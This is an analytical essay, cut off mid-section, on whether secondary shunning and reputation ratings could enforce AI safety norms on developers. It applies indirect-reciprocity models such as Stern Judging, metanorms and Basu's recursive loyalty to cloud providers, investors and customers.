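# Can reputation systems with secondary shunning stably enforce AI safety norms?

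## What secondary shunning is and what it would have to withstand

Secondary shunning is a way to enforce a norm without a court. People refuse to deal with anyone who has a bad rating for breaking the norm, and they also penalise third parties who keep dealing with the offender. Governments use a version of it when they impose secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for trading with a sanctioned target, and merchant coalitions have used it against cheats. If it were applied to artificial intelligence, a company that developed AI carelessly would lose its suppliers, investors and customers, and anyone who kept dealing with it would risk losing theirs.

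Suppose a developer trains its models on computers rented from a cloud provider, and a safety rater that most of the industry trusts gives the developer a failing grade. Several of the developer's business partners leave, but the cloud provider stays because the contract is worth a lot of money. The provider also serves a bank, a hospital chain and a few thousand other customers that have never dealt with the developer. Under secondary shunning, these customers should now leave the provider because it still serves the developer. But moving is expensive, the service hasn't gotten worse, and losing one hospital chain would barely affect the provider.

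The setting is realistic enough. Developers often rent computing power at scale because building the infrastructure costs so much up front, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. But some AI firms run their own data centres, and a threat aimed at cloud providers would have little effect on those firms.

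### The parts of the scheme

The scheme needs a norm, a rater, people who refuse to deal with badly rated developers, and people who penalise those who still do.

The norm is some agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable development. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) propose one possible line in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company has developed a system responsibly if most people would find its risks tolerable, given their severity, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. They acknowledge that responsibility comes in degrees but treat it as yes-or-no for convenience. A scheme of refusals has more need of a yes-or-no standard, because a supplier either signs the contract or doesn't.

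The rater decides whether each developer meets the safety norms. Raters of a sort already exist. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) covers a semiannual safety ranking in which Anthropic came highest. But ranking a developer last falls some way short of judging that others should stop doing business with it.

Only those who have something the developer wants can refuse to deal with it. Chip makers could decline to sell it processors, and cloud companies could decline to rent it computing time. Investors could withhold capital, and customers could stop paying for its models. Engineers could refuse to work there, and outside laboratories could turn down research collaborations. Askell and colleagues point out that when hardware, data or research talent is scarce, a company that secures it early gains an advantage over its competitors, so withholding a scarce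 input would presumably hurt the developer most. Customers can seldom tell how safe a complex AI system is, but a public rating would partly fix that.

The bank and the hospital chain have nothing to withhold from the developer, so they can only penalise the cloud provider. Secondary shunning thus gives a role to organisations with no direct leverage over the offender.

Askell and colleagues argue that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would themselves prefer. Caution takes time and money, and some of the harm from carelessness falls on people who never bought the product, so the market doesn't make the company pay for it. If many companies would rather be careful as long as the others were too, they face a collective action problem, and a credible threat of lost business is one way to change their incentives.

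### The donation game

The theory of indirect reciprocity bears most directly on such threats. Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because third parties treat people according to how those people treated others. In *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, Sigmund (2015) sums up the promise as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours", and adds that it sounds even more suspect than ordinary reciprocity.

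Its standard model is the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski had Swiss students play it for money, with *c* at 2 francs and *b* at 4. The students played under pseudonyms in groups of ten for six rounds, each acting once per round as donor and once as recipient. The experimenters told them that nobody could repay a gift directly, but every donor could see the recipient's past choices as a donor.

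If everyone always gives over six such rounds, each student pays out 12 francs and takes in 24, a gain of 12. If nobody gives, nobody gains. A student who keeps his money while the rest give regardless gains 24. But if the others check his record and give only to those who have given, he may collect 4 francs in the first round, before he has a record, and then nothing. Since he would gain 12 by giving, reputation makes giving the better policy even for someone who cares only about money.

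In the AI case, the cloud provider is the donor, the developer is the recipient, and doing business stands for giving. The analogy fits poorly in one respect, the punisher's incentives. A student who refuses to give saves 2 francs. Takahashi and Mashima (2006), in *The importance of subjectivity in perceptual errors*, note that refusing leaves the punisher better off in the laboratory game, so at first glance nobody needs a further reason to punish. A cloud provider who refuses a paying customer loses the sale, so it does need one.

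### From actions to ratings

An assessment rule turns an observed action into a new rating for whoever took it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) distinguishes it from the action rule, which prescribes what a player should do, for instance "help the good and refuse the bad". First-order assessment rules depend only on the act. Second-order rules also use the recipient's rating, and third-order rules add the donor's own previous rating. With two ratings and two possible acts, there are 4 first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules.

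Four rules get most of the attention. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* that these rules are the same for dealings with a good recipient and differ only in how they rate someone who meets a bad one.

| What the donor does | Image Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
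| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The bottom two rows determine the cloud provider's position. Under Image Scoring, it keeps its good name by serving the unsafe developer and loses it by refusing, which is the opposite of what anyone enforcing safety would want. Under Simple Standing, it keeps its good name either way. Stern Judging matches secondary shunning because it is the only one of the four rules that gives a provider a good rating for refusing the developer and a bad one for serving it. *Stern-Judging*, the paper that named the rule, reports simulations in which it emerged as the single winning norm, and attributes its success to its never being ambiguous, since every encounter has one good move and one bad one.

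The rule that the literature calls Shunning is harsher than secondary shunning, because anyone who encounters a badly rated party gets a bad rating, even if they refuse to deal with that party. Under this rule, the cloud provider would get a bad rating as soon as the unsafe developer asked it for a quote. Takahashi and Mashima call a player who uses the rule a strict discriminator, and they summarize the underlying idea as "the friend of my enemy is my enemy". That maxim describes secondary shunning quite well, but under the Shunning rule people who turn the enemy away also get a bad rating.

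In theory, Stern Judging lets the scheme punish third parties using only its rating rule and its action rule, with no separate mechanism. If the cloud provider serves a badly rated developer, the provider's own rating falls. The bank follows the same action rule as everyone else, which is to refuse the badly rated, so it then refuses the provider.

### Who holds the ratings

So far we have assumed that everyone shares one rating of each actor, which theorists call public assessment. Under private assessment, each observer forms its own rating, and observers may disagree. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) also studies an arrangement in between, where members of a group agree with one another but groups can differ. That may be closer to a world in which, say, American and Chinese companies trust different safety raters.

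In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024), a panel produces the public assessment. Each member judges an actor on one randomly chosen interaction, and the panel broadcasts a good rating if enough members approve. The panel cannot fine or pay anyone, so it affects behavior only by giving everyone the same ratings. Agreement matters because a provider that refuses a developer it considers unsafe looks bad to anyone who considers the developer safe. Under Stern Judging, such disagreements can eliminate cooperation.

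### What "stable" means

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, it earns more than any alternative that a few players try. In the Swiss game, a population that gives only to the well rated earns 2 francs per player per round. A newcomer who never gives soon gets a bad rating and earns nothing, so the others have no reason to copy him. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that only eight of the 256 third-order rules pass this kind of stability test under public assessment and also keep cooperation high. The eight include Simple Standing and Stern Judging but not Image Scoring or the Shunning rule.

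The test covers only newcomers who act differently while others still rate them by the prevailing rule. Sigmund warns that a rule can withstand every different way of acting and still be replaced by a different way of judging. He finds that when a population is split between Stern Judging and the milder rule that lets people help the badly rated, neither rule has a selective advantage. When the population also contains players who always help or never help, Stern Judging has only a slight edge. This is awkward for secondary shunning because the two rules differ only in the penalty on third parties. Once everyone is behaving well, little in the basic model keeps that penalty from lapsing.

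A bad safety norm could be as stable as a good one, so stability isn't evidence of a norm's merit either. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) shows that the threat of exclusion can sustain almost any custom, including a harmful one, as long as being excluded is worse than complying.

### Three tests

Even a scheme with the right rule would have to survive second-order free riding, rating errors and collusion.

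Second-order free riders benefit from enforcement but leave the burden to others. Henrich and Boyd describe them as cooperating in the main activity but failing to punish, and so doing better than the people who punish. The bank could easily become one by approving of the safety norm and having no dealings with the developer, but staying with its cloud provider. If every customer does this, the provider loses nothing by keeping the developer on. One could penalise the bank in turn, and then whoever deals with the bank, but Takahashi and Mashima point out that this regress has no natural end.

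Rating errors are mistakes by the rater. Glynatsi and colleagues write *μ* for the probability that a rater assigns the opposite of the rating its own rule prescribes. Jiang and colleagues set their error rate at 0.02. Secondary penalties spread the effects of these errors. If a rater wrongly condemns a careful developer, the developer's suppliers commit an offence by keeping their ordinary contracts with it, and the suppliers' customers then have to choose whether to drop them or risk a penalty too.

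Collusion covers agreements to get round the scheme. A developer might bribe the rater for a good grade, as in Kessinger and Plotkin's model. A provider and its largest customers might agree to ignore the rating, or the provider might serve the developer through an obscure company. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru find in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that a central authority makes such systems simpler and harder for outsiders to manipulate, but can also become a single point of failure. Even an evolutionarily stable scheme may not withstand collusion, because evolutionary stability concerns deviators who are rare and act alone.

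### Staying up and getting started

A scheme could pass all three tests and still never come into being. In the donation game, discriminating players, who help only the well rated, and defectors can each resist invasion by the other once established, so the starting numbers decide which side wins. Under Jiang and colleagues' formula and error rates, discriminating players must make up about 53% of the population before their share grows without outside help if the benefit is twice the cost, and about 21% if it is five times the cost. These thresholds are the same under all four assessment rules. They can't be applied to the AI industry, where refusing costs money, but a similar tipping point seems likely there.

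Kessinger and Plotkin leave the founding of a rating institution to political science and ask only whether cooperation lasts once the institution exists. Panchanathan and Boyd also consider how cooperation starts. They model players who contribute to a shared project and refuse help to anyone who did not. Such players persist once they are common, but they fail when they are rare in a population where people already help one another and ignore the project, because the majority sees them refusing help to people in good standing and thinks worse of them. Companies already have reputations for paying on time and honouring contracts, and safety plays little part in these. The first hospital chain to leave a cloud provider over someone else's safety rating might therefore look like an unreliable customer.

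## Why anyone would refuse a profitable deal

Under image scoring, people who refuse to help a cheat look like cheats themselves, which is much the same problem that the hospital chain had. The rule comes from *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), which argued that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two people never meet again.

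Suppose the students in the Swiss game, where giving costs 2 francs and brings the recipient 4, rated one another this way. One of them is paired with a student who has never given anything. If he refuses to give, he saves 2 francs, but the others rate him bad and the next donor withholds the 4 francs he would otherwise have received. He ends up 2 francs worse off than if he had given. But Roberts notes in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) that giving to such people erodes cooperation in the whole group.

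In *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, Okada (2020) finds three faults in the rule, including the loss of standing. Another is that in a population of only image scorers and people who help everyone, the two types behave identically, so nothing stops the unconditional helpers from multiplying. Accidents also cause refusals to spread, because someone who meant to help but couldn't gets a bad score, and the next person refuses him and gets one too. Unconditional helpers gradually replace the scorers, and then people who never help enter the population and exploit the helpers. Okada counts the unconditional helpers as second-order free riders.

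Roberts avoids the problem by letting players choose whom in their group to help, or to help nobody. In his model, image scores produced cycles of cooperation and defection when players were paired at random, but cooperation was almost complete when they could choose partners. A player who can choose doesn't need to turn anyone down, because he can help somebody else. Markets are more like partner choice than random pairing. But a cloud provider with spare capacity can serve both a careful developer and a careless one, so it still has to decide whether to turn the careless one away.

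### Excusing the refusal

The usual fix for Image Scoring is to take the recipient's rating into account. Leimar and Hammerstein had already cast doubt on Image Scoring in 2001, and Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that it cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors. A standing strategy can support it and is evolutionarily stable, but observers also need some idea of why people acted as they did. In most later models, they get this from the recipient's rating.

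Under Simple Standing, the student who refuses to pay the miser keeps his 2 francs and his good reputation. He is now 2 francs better off than a classmate who pays, so self-interest is enough to make him refuse.

The leading eight, the rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa singled out, all contain this repair. Glynatsi and colleagues summarize their shared features in four principles. Good players help good players and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good player becomes bad. A good player may refuse a bad one without losing standing, and a bad player can recover by helping a good one.

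The eight norms differ in how they rate a good player who helps a bad one. Under four, including Simple Standing, he keeps his good rating, and under the other four, including Stern Judging, he gets a bad one. So cooperation in the donation game can be stable with or without the penalty on third parties.

### Shunning as a way to save money

AI safety is more like a collective task than a series of favours. In their 2004 paper on second-order free riding, Panchanathan and Boyd model this kind of problem by dividing a population into groups of *n* people. Each person first decides whether to give up *C* for a project that produces a benefit *B* for the rest of the group. The group then has rounds of mutual aid. In each round, one randomly chosen member needs help, and every other member can give up *c* to provide him with *b*. Another round follows with probability *w*.

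Reputation connects the two stages. Anyone who didn't contribute to the project is permanently in bad standing. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing also loses her good standing, but she can regain it by helping in a later round. People who intend to help fail by accident with probability *e*.

Defectors neither contribute nor help. Cooperators contribute and then try to help everyone. The third type contributes and then helps only those in good standing. The paper calls these players Shunners, though they don't live under the Shunning rule, which would give them a bad rating for refusing. Once Shunners are common, Defectors cannot invade if

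((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *we*) > *C*

The left side is what a Shunner can expect to gain from mutual aid, and a Defector gives all of it up to save *C*. In the paper's main example, the group has 100 people, *b* is 2, *c* is 1, *C* is 5 and *e* is 0.05. When *w* is 0.95, mutual aid lasts 20 rounds on average and the left side is about 17.9, far more than the 5 a Defector saves.

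The second-order free riders here are the Cooperators, who do their share of the project but also help people in bad standing. Shunners can hold out against them as long as *wec* is greater than zero, meaning that mutual aid continues (*w*), people sometimes fail by accident (*e*), and helping uses some of the helper's resources (*c*). Each time a person in bad standing needs help, a Cooperator gives up *c* and a Shunner keeps it. If nobody failed by accident, everyone in a population of Shunners and Cooperators would be in good standing, and the two types would earn the same. By contrast, in models where punishing uses up resources, accidents hurt the punishers, because they have to keep giving up resources that everyone else keeps.

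Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who receive aid but don't give it. In his simplified version of the model, cooperation unravels once these second-round defectors enter the population. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply alongside the objection, and the rules of their original model suggest that a lone second-round defector would do badly. He contributes 5 to the project and starts in good standing, but loses that standing the first time he fails to help. With the figures above, he can expect about 1.9 from mutual aid, which is less than he contributed, while a Shunner can expect 17.9. A large number of second-round defectors would be more dangerous, because good standing is worth less when fewer people give help.

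### Withholding help and paying to punish

Refusing help is a mild punishment. Someone could also pay to harm the offender, as a company might by funding a lawsuit against a careless developer. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) adds this option to the donation game, so a donor can help, refuse, or spend *α* to take *β* away from the recipient. It covers all 64 assessment rules that depend on the donor's act and the recipient's rating, each paired with all nine ways of treating good and bad recipients.

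Only two of the nine strategies sustain cooperation. In both, players help those in good standing. They either refuse to help those in bad standing or punish them at a loss to themselves. Refusal is stable under suitable rules when 1 − 2*μ* exceeds *c*/*b*, where *μ* is the rating error. Punishment can remain stable when ratings are less accurate, because a player in bad standing loses *β* as well as the help. But it usually leaves the population worse off, since punisher and punished both lose and some of the punished have done nothing wrong.

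In their numerical example, *b* is 2, *c* is 1, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 2. Withholding help gives the population the highest average payoff as long as raters err less than 25% of the time. Paid punishment is best only for error rates between 25% and about 29%, and above that people would do better if nobody helped anyone. If *β* is 2.5 or more, paid punishment is never best. Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated two groups, one using each method, whose members sometimes moved to the group with higher payoffs. The more efficient method quickly took over.

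Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, find that costly punishment does work well in some circumstances. Suppose people know the recipient's rating only with probability *p*. Withholding help then sustains cooperation only if *pb* > *c*, whereas costly punishment requires *p*(*b* + *β*) to exceed both *c* and *α*. With the same numbers as before, *p* must be above one half for withholding help to work, but only above one quarter for costly punishment. Both methods lead to full cooperation, because players give anyone with an unknown rating the benefit of the doubt and rarely have to carry out the threat. They conclude that costly punishment can deter free riders but should be rare.

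On this model, a safety scheme should treat developers that no rater has examined yet as good, and penalize only those with a definite bad rating.

### The two stability conditions

Glynatsi and colleagues work out exactly when a rule is evolutionarily stable under public assessment, for any error rate. Their result is simplest when the rating depends only on the donor's act and the recipient's rating, the case that Kim and Murase set out. Let *R*(*X*, *A*) be the probability that a donor gets a good rating after doing *A* to a recipient rated *X*, allowing for rating errors. *X* is G for good or B for bad, and *A* is C for helping or D for refusing. Let Δ*v* be how much more a player can expect to earn in the long run with a good rating than with a bad one. Helping the good and refusing the bad is then stable exactly when

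[*R*(G, C) − *R*(G, D)] × Δ*v* > *c*

[*R*(B, C) − *R*(B, D)] × Δ*v* < *c*

Under the first condition, helping a good recipient must improve the donor's prospects by more than the donor gives up by helping. Under the second, helping a bad recipient must improve those prospects by less than the donor gives up, because otherwise people would help bad recipients too.

Under these rules Δ*v* equals *b*. A player gets a new rating each time he is a donor, and between those times he is a recipient once on average. A good rating therefore brings him one extra benefit before it is replaced.

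The four main assessment rules share the first condition, which comes to (1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*, but differ on the second. With the Swiss stakes and a 2% error rate, the left side is 3.84 francs and the right side is 2 francs, so the first condition holds.

| Rule | How much helping a bad recipient changes the chance of a good rating | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 1 − 2*μ* | (1 − 2*μ*)*b* < *c* |
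| Simple Standing | 0 | 0 < *c* |
| Stern Judging | −(1 − 2*μ*) | −(1 − 2*μ*)*b* < *c* |
| Shunning rule | 0 | 0 < *c* |

Image Scoring can't be stable, because the same quantity would have to be both larger and smaller than *c*. The other three rules meet the second condition automatically. But under the Shunning rule, only half of players are in good standing according to Glynatsi and colleagues' formula, however rare errors are, so half of all requests for help are refused.

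Simple Standing and Stern Judging are stable at exactly the same benefit-to-cost ratios, so penalising people who help the bad doesn't let cooperation survive at lower ratios. The penalty does put deviants at a greater disadvantage. Glynatsi and colleagues found this when they compared the two rules against every other way of acting, and they suggest that it may explain why Stern Judging has done so well in evolutionary simulations.

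Kim and Murase also consider observers who see only some of what people do. The two conditions don't change as long as an unobserved act leaves the old rating in place. If observers see one act in ten, each act is a tenth as likely to affect the donor's rating, but the resulting rating lasts ten times as long. This works only if players stay in the game long enough for their ratings to affect how others treat them.

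### When refusing costs money

None of these papers covers a cloud provider that loses a sale by refusing. The derivation below extends their results to this case, which requires only a small change to the second condition.

Let *g* be the provider's gain from dealing with the developer, and let *V* be the value of its good standing, meaning what it earns from trading with everyone else and would lose if all of them shunned it. If it refuses the developer, it gives up *g* and keeps *V* with probability *R*(B, D). If it deals, it earns *g* for certain and keeps *V* with probability *R*(B, C). Refusing is therefore the better choice only if

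[*R*(B, D) − *R*(B, C)] × *V* > *g*

This is the second stability condition with *V* in place of Δ*v* and −*g* in place of *c*. The change of sign matters a great deal. Under Simple Standing and the Shunning rule the provider's rating doesn't depend on its choice, so the left side is zero and it should take the money. Under Image Scoring the left side is negative. Only Stern Judging can make refusal worthwhile, and if raters make no mistakes, it does so when

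*V* > *g*

In the donation game, players would refuse to help the badly rated even without a penalty on third parties, because refusing saves them *c*. Here the scheme depends on that penalty, because a cloud provider that refuses a developer gives up a profitable deal. If the penalty were no longer applied, the provider would go back to the developer.

Like Stern Judging, three other norms in the leading eight penalise a well-rated provider for dealing with a bad developer. But they don't reward a provider that has already lost its good reputation for breaking off the relationship. Under Stern Judging, that provider can recover its reputation by refusing the developer the next time. This seems valuable in practice, because some companies will miss or ignore the first rating, and a scheme should give them a reason to change their minds.

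The first stability condition is easy to meet in commerce because providers already profit from serving well-rated developers. Unlike in the donation game, where the difficulty is getting people to give, the difficulty here is getting providers to refuse profitable deals.

Panchanathan and Boyd's solution doesn't work here either. Their Shunners beat Cooperators because each refusal saves *c*. If each refusal cost *g* instead, companies that behave responsibly but sell to everyone would beat those that shun. Such companies might well approve of the safety norm, and some might help pay for the rater.

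Refusing a commercial deal is more like costly punishment than like withholding a gift. The provider loses *g* by refusing, much as a punisher in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model spends *α*, and the developer loses its own gain from the contract. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that costly punishment usually makes the population poorer, so secondary shunning may do the same, especially if bad ratings are common. The losses would be much smaller if providers rarely had to carry out the threat to refuse.

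### Two worked examples

Suppose the provider would earn 10 million dollars a year from the developer and 30 million from everyone else. If everyone else would shun it for dealing with the developer, it would earn 20 million more by refusing. A small rating error doesn't change this. If raters get 2% of ratings wrong, the threat of shunning is worth 0.96 × 30, or 28.8 million, still far more than the 10 million from the developer.

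Suppose a software company's main product runs on the developer's model, and no other model does the job nearly as well. The company earns 40 million a year by using the model, and would earn 30 million from its other business if it stopped. Even if every other customer and supplier stops dealing with it, the company is 10 million a year better off staying with the developer. A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because the others have already taken away everything they can.

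The comparison implies that a developer whose models are far ahead of its rivals' will be the hardest to isolate, because it gives its business partners the largest *g*. If its lead comes partly from cutting corners on safety, the scheme is weakest against the kind of developer it is most needed to restrain.

Offering a substitute could do more than threatening a larger loss. If a safer rival brings out a model that would earn the software company 32 million a year, staying with the unsafe developer is worth only 8 million more than switching. That brings *g* back below *V* without any change in the penalty. Likewise, a provider's *g* should be measured against the next best use of what it sells. A provider that drops the developer may lose very little when computing power is scarce, because it can rent the same machines to someone else, but it loses nearly the whole profit on the contract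 when it has idle machines.

*V* also varies between companies. A large cloud provider with thousands of other customers has a lot to lose. A contractor that has built one data centre for one developer may have hardly any other business, and so little to lose if everyone else shuns it. Secondary shunning would probably work better on diversified companies than on the specialised suppliers that a developer depends on most.

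*g* is also unlikely to stay fixed once the shunning begins. As other suppliers leave, the developer has fewer alternatives and should be willing to pay more to those that remain. The last cloud provider willing to serve it might be able to charge almost anything. Our provider could be safely deterred at 10 million, then receive an offer of 35 million after its competitors have left.

Making bad ratings last longer would raise *V*, at least against one-off deals. Glynatsi and colleagues find that a good reputation is worth more under rules that make a bad one harder to escape. If a supplier can earn 40 million from a single shipment of processors, losing 30 million of other trade for a year won't stop it, but losing that trade for two years would. A longer penalty achieves nothing against a contract that brings in 40 million every year, because the gain continues for as long as the loss does.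 Longer penalties would also make every mistaken rating more harmful.

The inequality leaves out the cost of running the rater. It covers only the provider's choice, so the developer might lose its suppliers and still decline to become safer. It also assumes that everyone else shuns a provider that deals with the developer. If only half of its other trade is at risk, the provider in the first example stands to lose 15 million instead of 30, and an offer of 20 million from the developer would be enough to keep it. The bank and the hospital chain must also weigh what they would lose by shunning, because leaving a good cloud provider means refusing a profitable deal.

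## How many layers of penalty and how many participants are needed

If the bank stays with its cloud provider, someone has to penalise the bank, someone else has to penalise anyone who doesn't, and so on without end. Ending the chain after, say, three layers doesn't help, because nobody penalises the companies in the third layer for doing nothing. They therefore have no reason to take on the burden of shunning. The companies in the second layer can then safely do nothing too, and so can those in the first.

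### Penalties for failing to penalise

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test the effect of one extra layer of penalty. He called the extra rule a metanorm, a norm that people must enforce other norms. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and ran it for much longer.

Twenty players repeatedly get a chance to cheat. Cheating earns 3 points and makes every other player lose 1. Each chance has a known, randomly drawn probability that any given player will see the cheating. A player who sees it can give up 2 points to make the cheater lose 9. Players differ in boldness, which is how much risk of detection they accept, and in vengefulness, which is how often they punish. After every four rounds, the high scorers leave two copies of themselves and the low scorers leave none, with occasional mutations.

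With only this one layer of punishment, vengefulness falls, boldness rises and the norm collapses. Axelrod then let players also punish anyone who saw cheating and ignored it. As before, the punisher lost 2 points and the punished player lost 9. The norm became established in all five of his 100-generation runs.

Galan and Izquierdo did 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the norm working too well. Cautious players cheat only when hardly anyone is likely to see. A player who sees the cheating and doesn't punish it is then very unlikely to be caught, so he saves 2 points at almost no risk. Vengefulness declines while there is little to punish, and when bolder players appear, too few players are still willing to punish them.

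Surprisingly, the norm lasted in almost all runs when the reward for cheating rose from 3 points to 10. More frequent cheating gave players more occasions to catch those who left it unpunished. But if developers hardly ever broke a safety norm, companies might seldom find out which of their partners were still willing to enforce it.

The result also depends on how harshly players punish those who let violators off. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the cost and the harm of this second-layer punishment by ten, the norm soon collapsed. They consider the smaller figures more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at the others for not complaining. Similarly, people might condemn a careless developer, and perhaps its cloud provider, but probably few would close their accounts at the bank because it uses that provider.

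Henrich and Boyd are more hopeful that a limited number of layers is enough. In their model, people copy whoever does well but also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. If offences happen only by mistake, punishers rarely have to act, and those who punish the lenient act even less often, because two mistakes must occur in a row. People therefore gain less by not punishing at each further layer, and at some layer even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs that gain. That layer then supports all the ones below it.

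For a single layer of punishment to last, people must give some weight to copying the majority. The minimum weight is roughly the error rate times the punisher's loss, divided by the punished person's loss. If people make mistakes 2% of the time and punishers lose half as much as the people they punish, the minimum is only 1%. Without any punishment, the weight would have to exceed 50% to sustain cooperation.

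Companies copy one another, so some of this probably applies to them. But if a developer stays careless for years, suppliers that shun it lose *g*, their gain from dealing with it, every year. Conformity would then have to outweigh a steady loss rather than the occasional loss caused by a rare mistake.

### One rating for every layer

Another solution is to define the offence to include failing to punish it. The idea goes back to Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales* (1976), in which people follow caste rules because third parties would stop doing business with anyone who broke them. Those third parties shun the rule-breaker because they would otherwise become outcasts themselves.

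Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, turns this into a story about an unwanted king who demands a tribute. A person is disloyal if he doesn't pay the king or if he trades with someone who is disloyal. Because this definition is recursive, it covers anyone who trades with a non-payer, anyone who trades with that person, and so on, without any further rules.

Each person in Basu's economy owns a different good and needs some of every good. Suppose three people have 4 units each, and the king takes 1 unit from each of them. They trade the rest, and everyone ends up with 1 unit of each good. Without the king they would have had a third more. But if one of them keeps his tribute and the other two refuse to trade with him, he has 4 units of his own good and none of the others. In this model that is worth nothing to him, so he hands over the tribute.

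The king doesn't need to punish anybody. Basu notes that even without a king, people could go on wasting 1 unit each as a ritual. They keep giving up the unit because they believe the others would shun them if they stopped. Basu checks this belief and finds that a second person would refuse to trade with the rebel, provided he expects a third to shun him for trading. Basu concedes that this is only a first-order check, because it takes the second person's own belief for granted. The recursive rule ends this regress only as long as people expect one another to follow it.

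Stern Judging is recursive in the same way, so it provides as many layers of penalty as necessary with only one rating per company. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows more generally that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

Kandori also shows that cooperation can survive when people know only what has happened to them. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain in *Sustaining Cooperation* that in large groups this relies on contagion, where one person's cheating sets off a spreading refusal to cooperate. This would be a poor way to discipline a developer, because companies that had never heard of the developer would refuse to deal with each other. With labels, companies can refuse to deal with those with bad ratings and keep trading with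 everyone else.

Someone has to keep the labels up to date, though. In *Constructing Social Division to Support Cooperation*, Choy (2016) finds it implausible that people could learn through gossip whom their partners' partners' partners have dealt with. He thinks a system like Akerlof's needs a central body to collect the information and direct the punishments. He identifies the caste panchayat, an assembly that governs a caste within an Indian village, as such a body.

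One of his cases comes from the Chamar caste in Uttar Pradesh. In May 1954, a man whose own village had expelled him from the caste visited another village without mentioning the expulsion, and his host shared a midday meal with him. When the news came out, the host's panchayat declared him an outcaste too. The host hadn't known he was breaking a rule, and his punishment was as severe as his guest's.

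Among the Nandiwallas of Maharashtra, where the panchayat seems to play no part in spreading the news of who has broken a rule, people shun offenders much less strictly. They say they wouldn't give an offender even fire, but they give him matches, drink with him and visit his tent. A family that honours a marriage agreement with him usually pays a small fine.

An AI safety scheme that relied on gossip would probably resemble the Nandiwallas more than the Chamars. To enforce the recursive rule as strictly as the Chamars did, the rater would have to assess cloud providers, banks and hospital chains as well as a handful of developers, and know who was still trading with whom.

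### Keeping apart without the extra layers

Choy's own model uses no penalties for leniency. People belong to groups that differ only in name, and each person has several long-term partners. Anyone who cheats a partner loses that relationship and has to search for a new one. The harder it is to find a new partner, the more a person's current partners can safely trust them.

Let *G* be the number of groups, *γ* the number whose members he is expected to deal with, *c* the cost of each search, and *δ* the weight he puts on the next period compared with this one. Partners can trust him as long as his one-off gain from cheating is no more than

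*δ* × (*G*/*γ*) × *c*

With two groups and *δc* equal to 5, someone who deals only with his own group can be trusted as long as cheating would gain him no more than 10. If he starts dealing with both groups, he can find a new partner twice as easily, so the limit drops to 5. All his partners then cooperate less with him. If he has enough partners, gaining one new partner from the other group isn't worth that loss.

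His partners don't need the threat of punishment to keep them from being lenient, because trusting him less is in their own interest. Something similar could happen in the AI industry if serving a careless developer were a real sign that a cloud provider would be careless with other customers' data. The bank would then leave to protect itself. But the penalties in Choy's model are mild, and they lose their force when courts and contracts improve, since people can then profit from dealing with outsiders they don't trust. Banks and cloud providers already trade under enforceable contracts, so I expect this effect to be fairly weak among them.

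### The same rule can enforce a bad norm

Everyone in Basu's economy obeys a king whom nobody wants. Boyd and Richerson reached a similar conclusion about evolving populations in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). If punishment is severe enough, a strategy of cooperating, punishing those who don't, and punishing those who fail to punish is evolutionarily stable. But the same kind of strategy can stabilise almost any other behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group, as can Panchanathan and Boyd's threat of exclusion.

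*Striving for Balance in Economics* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2016) lists child marriage and female genital mutilation among the norms that marginalise certain groups or are good for almost nobody. An AI safety norm could go wrong in more mundane ways, such as by requiring an expensive test that detects nothing or a certificate that only the largest developers can afford.

Asking the participants wouldn't settle the matter either. The people in Basu's economy would all vote to remove the king, and they would be right. But AI companies might also vote to remove a good safety norm, because much of its benefit goes to people outside the industry. Better evidence would be whether developers that meet the norm cause less harm than those that don't.

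### How many companies must take part

None of these papers works out how many companies a safety scheme would need, so this estimate is new. Suppose that every company could earn *g* from the unsafe developer, and that its trade with everyone else is worth *V* and spread evenly across the market. A share *x* of companies shuns strictly, trading only with one another. The rest trade with the developer and among themselves.

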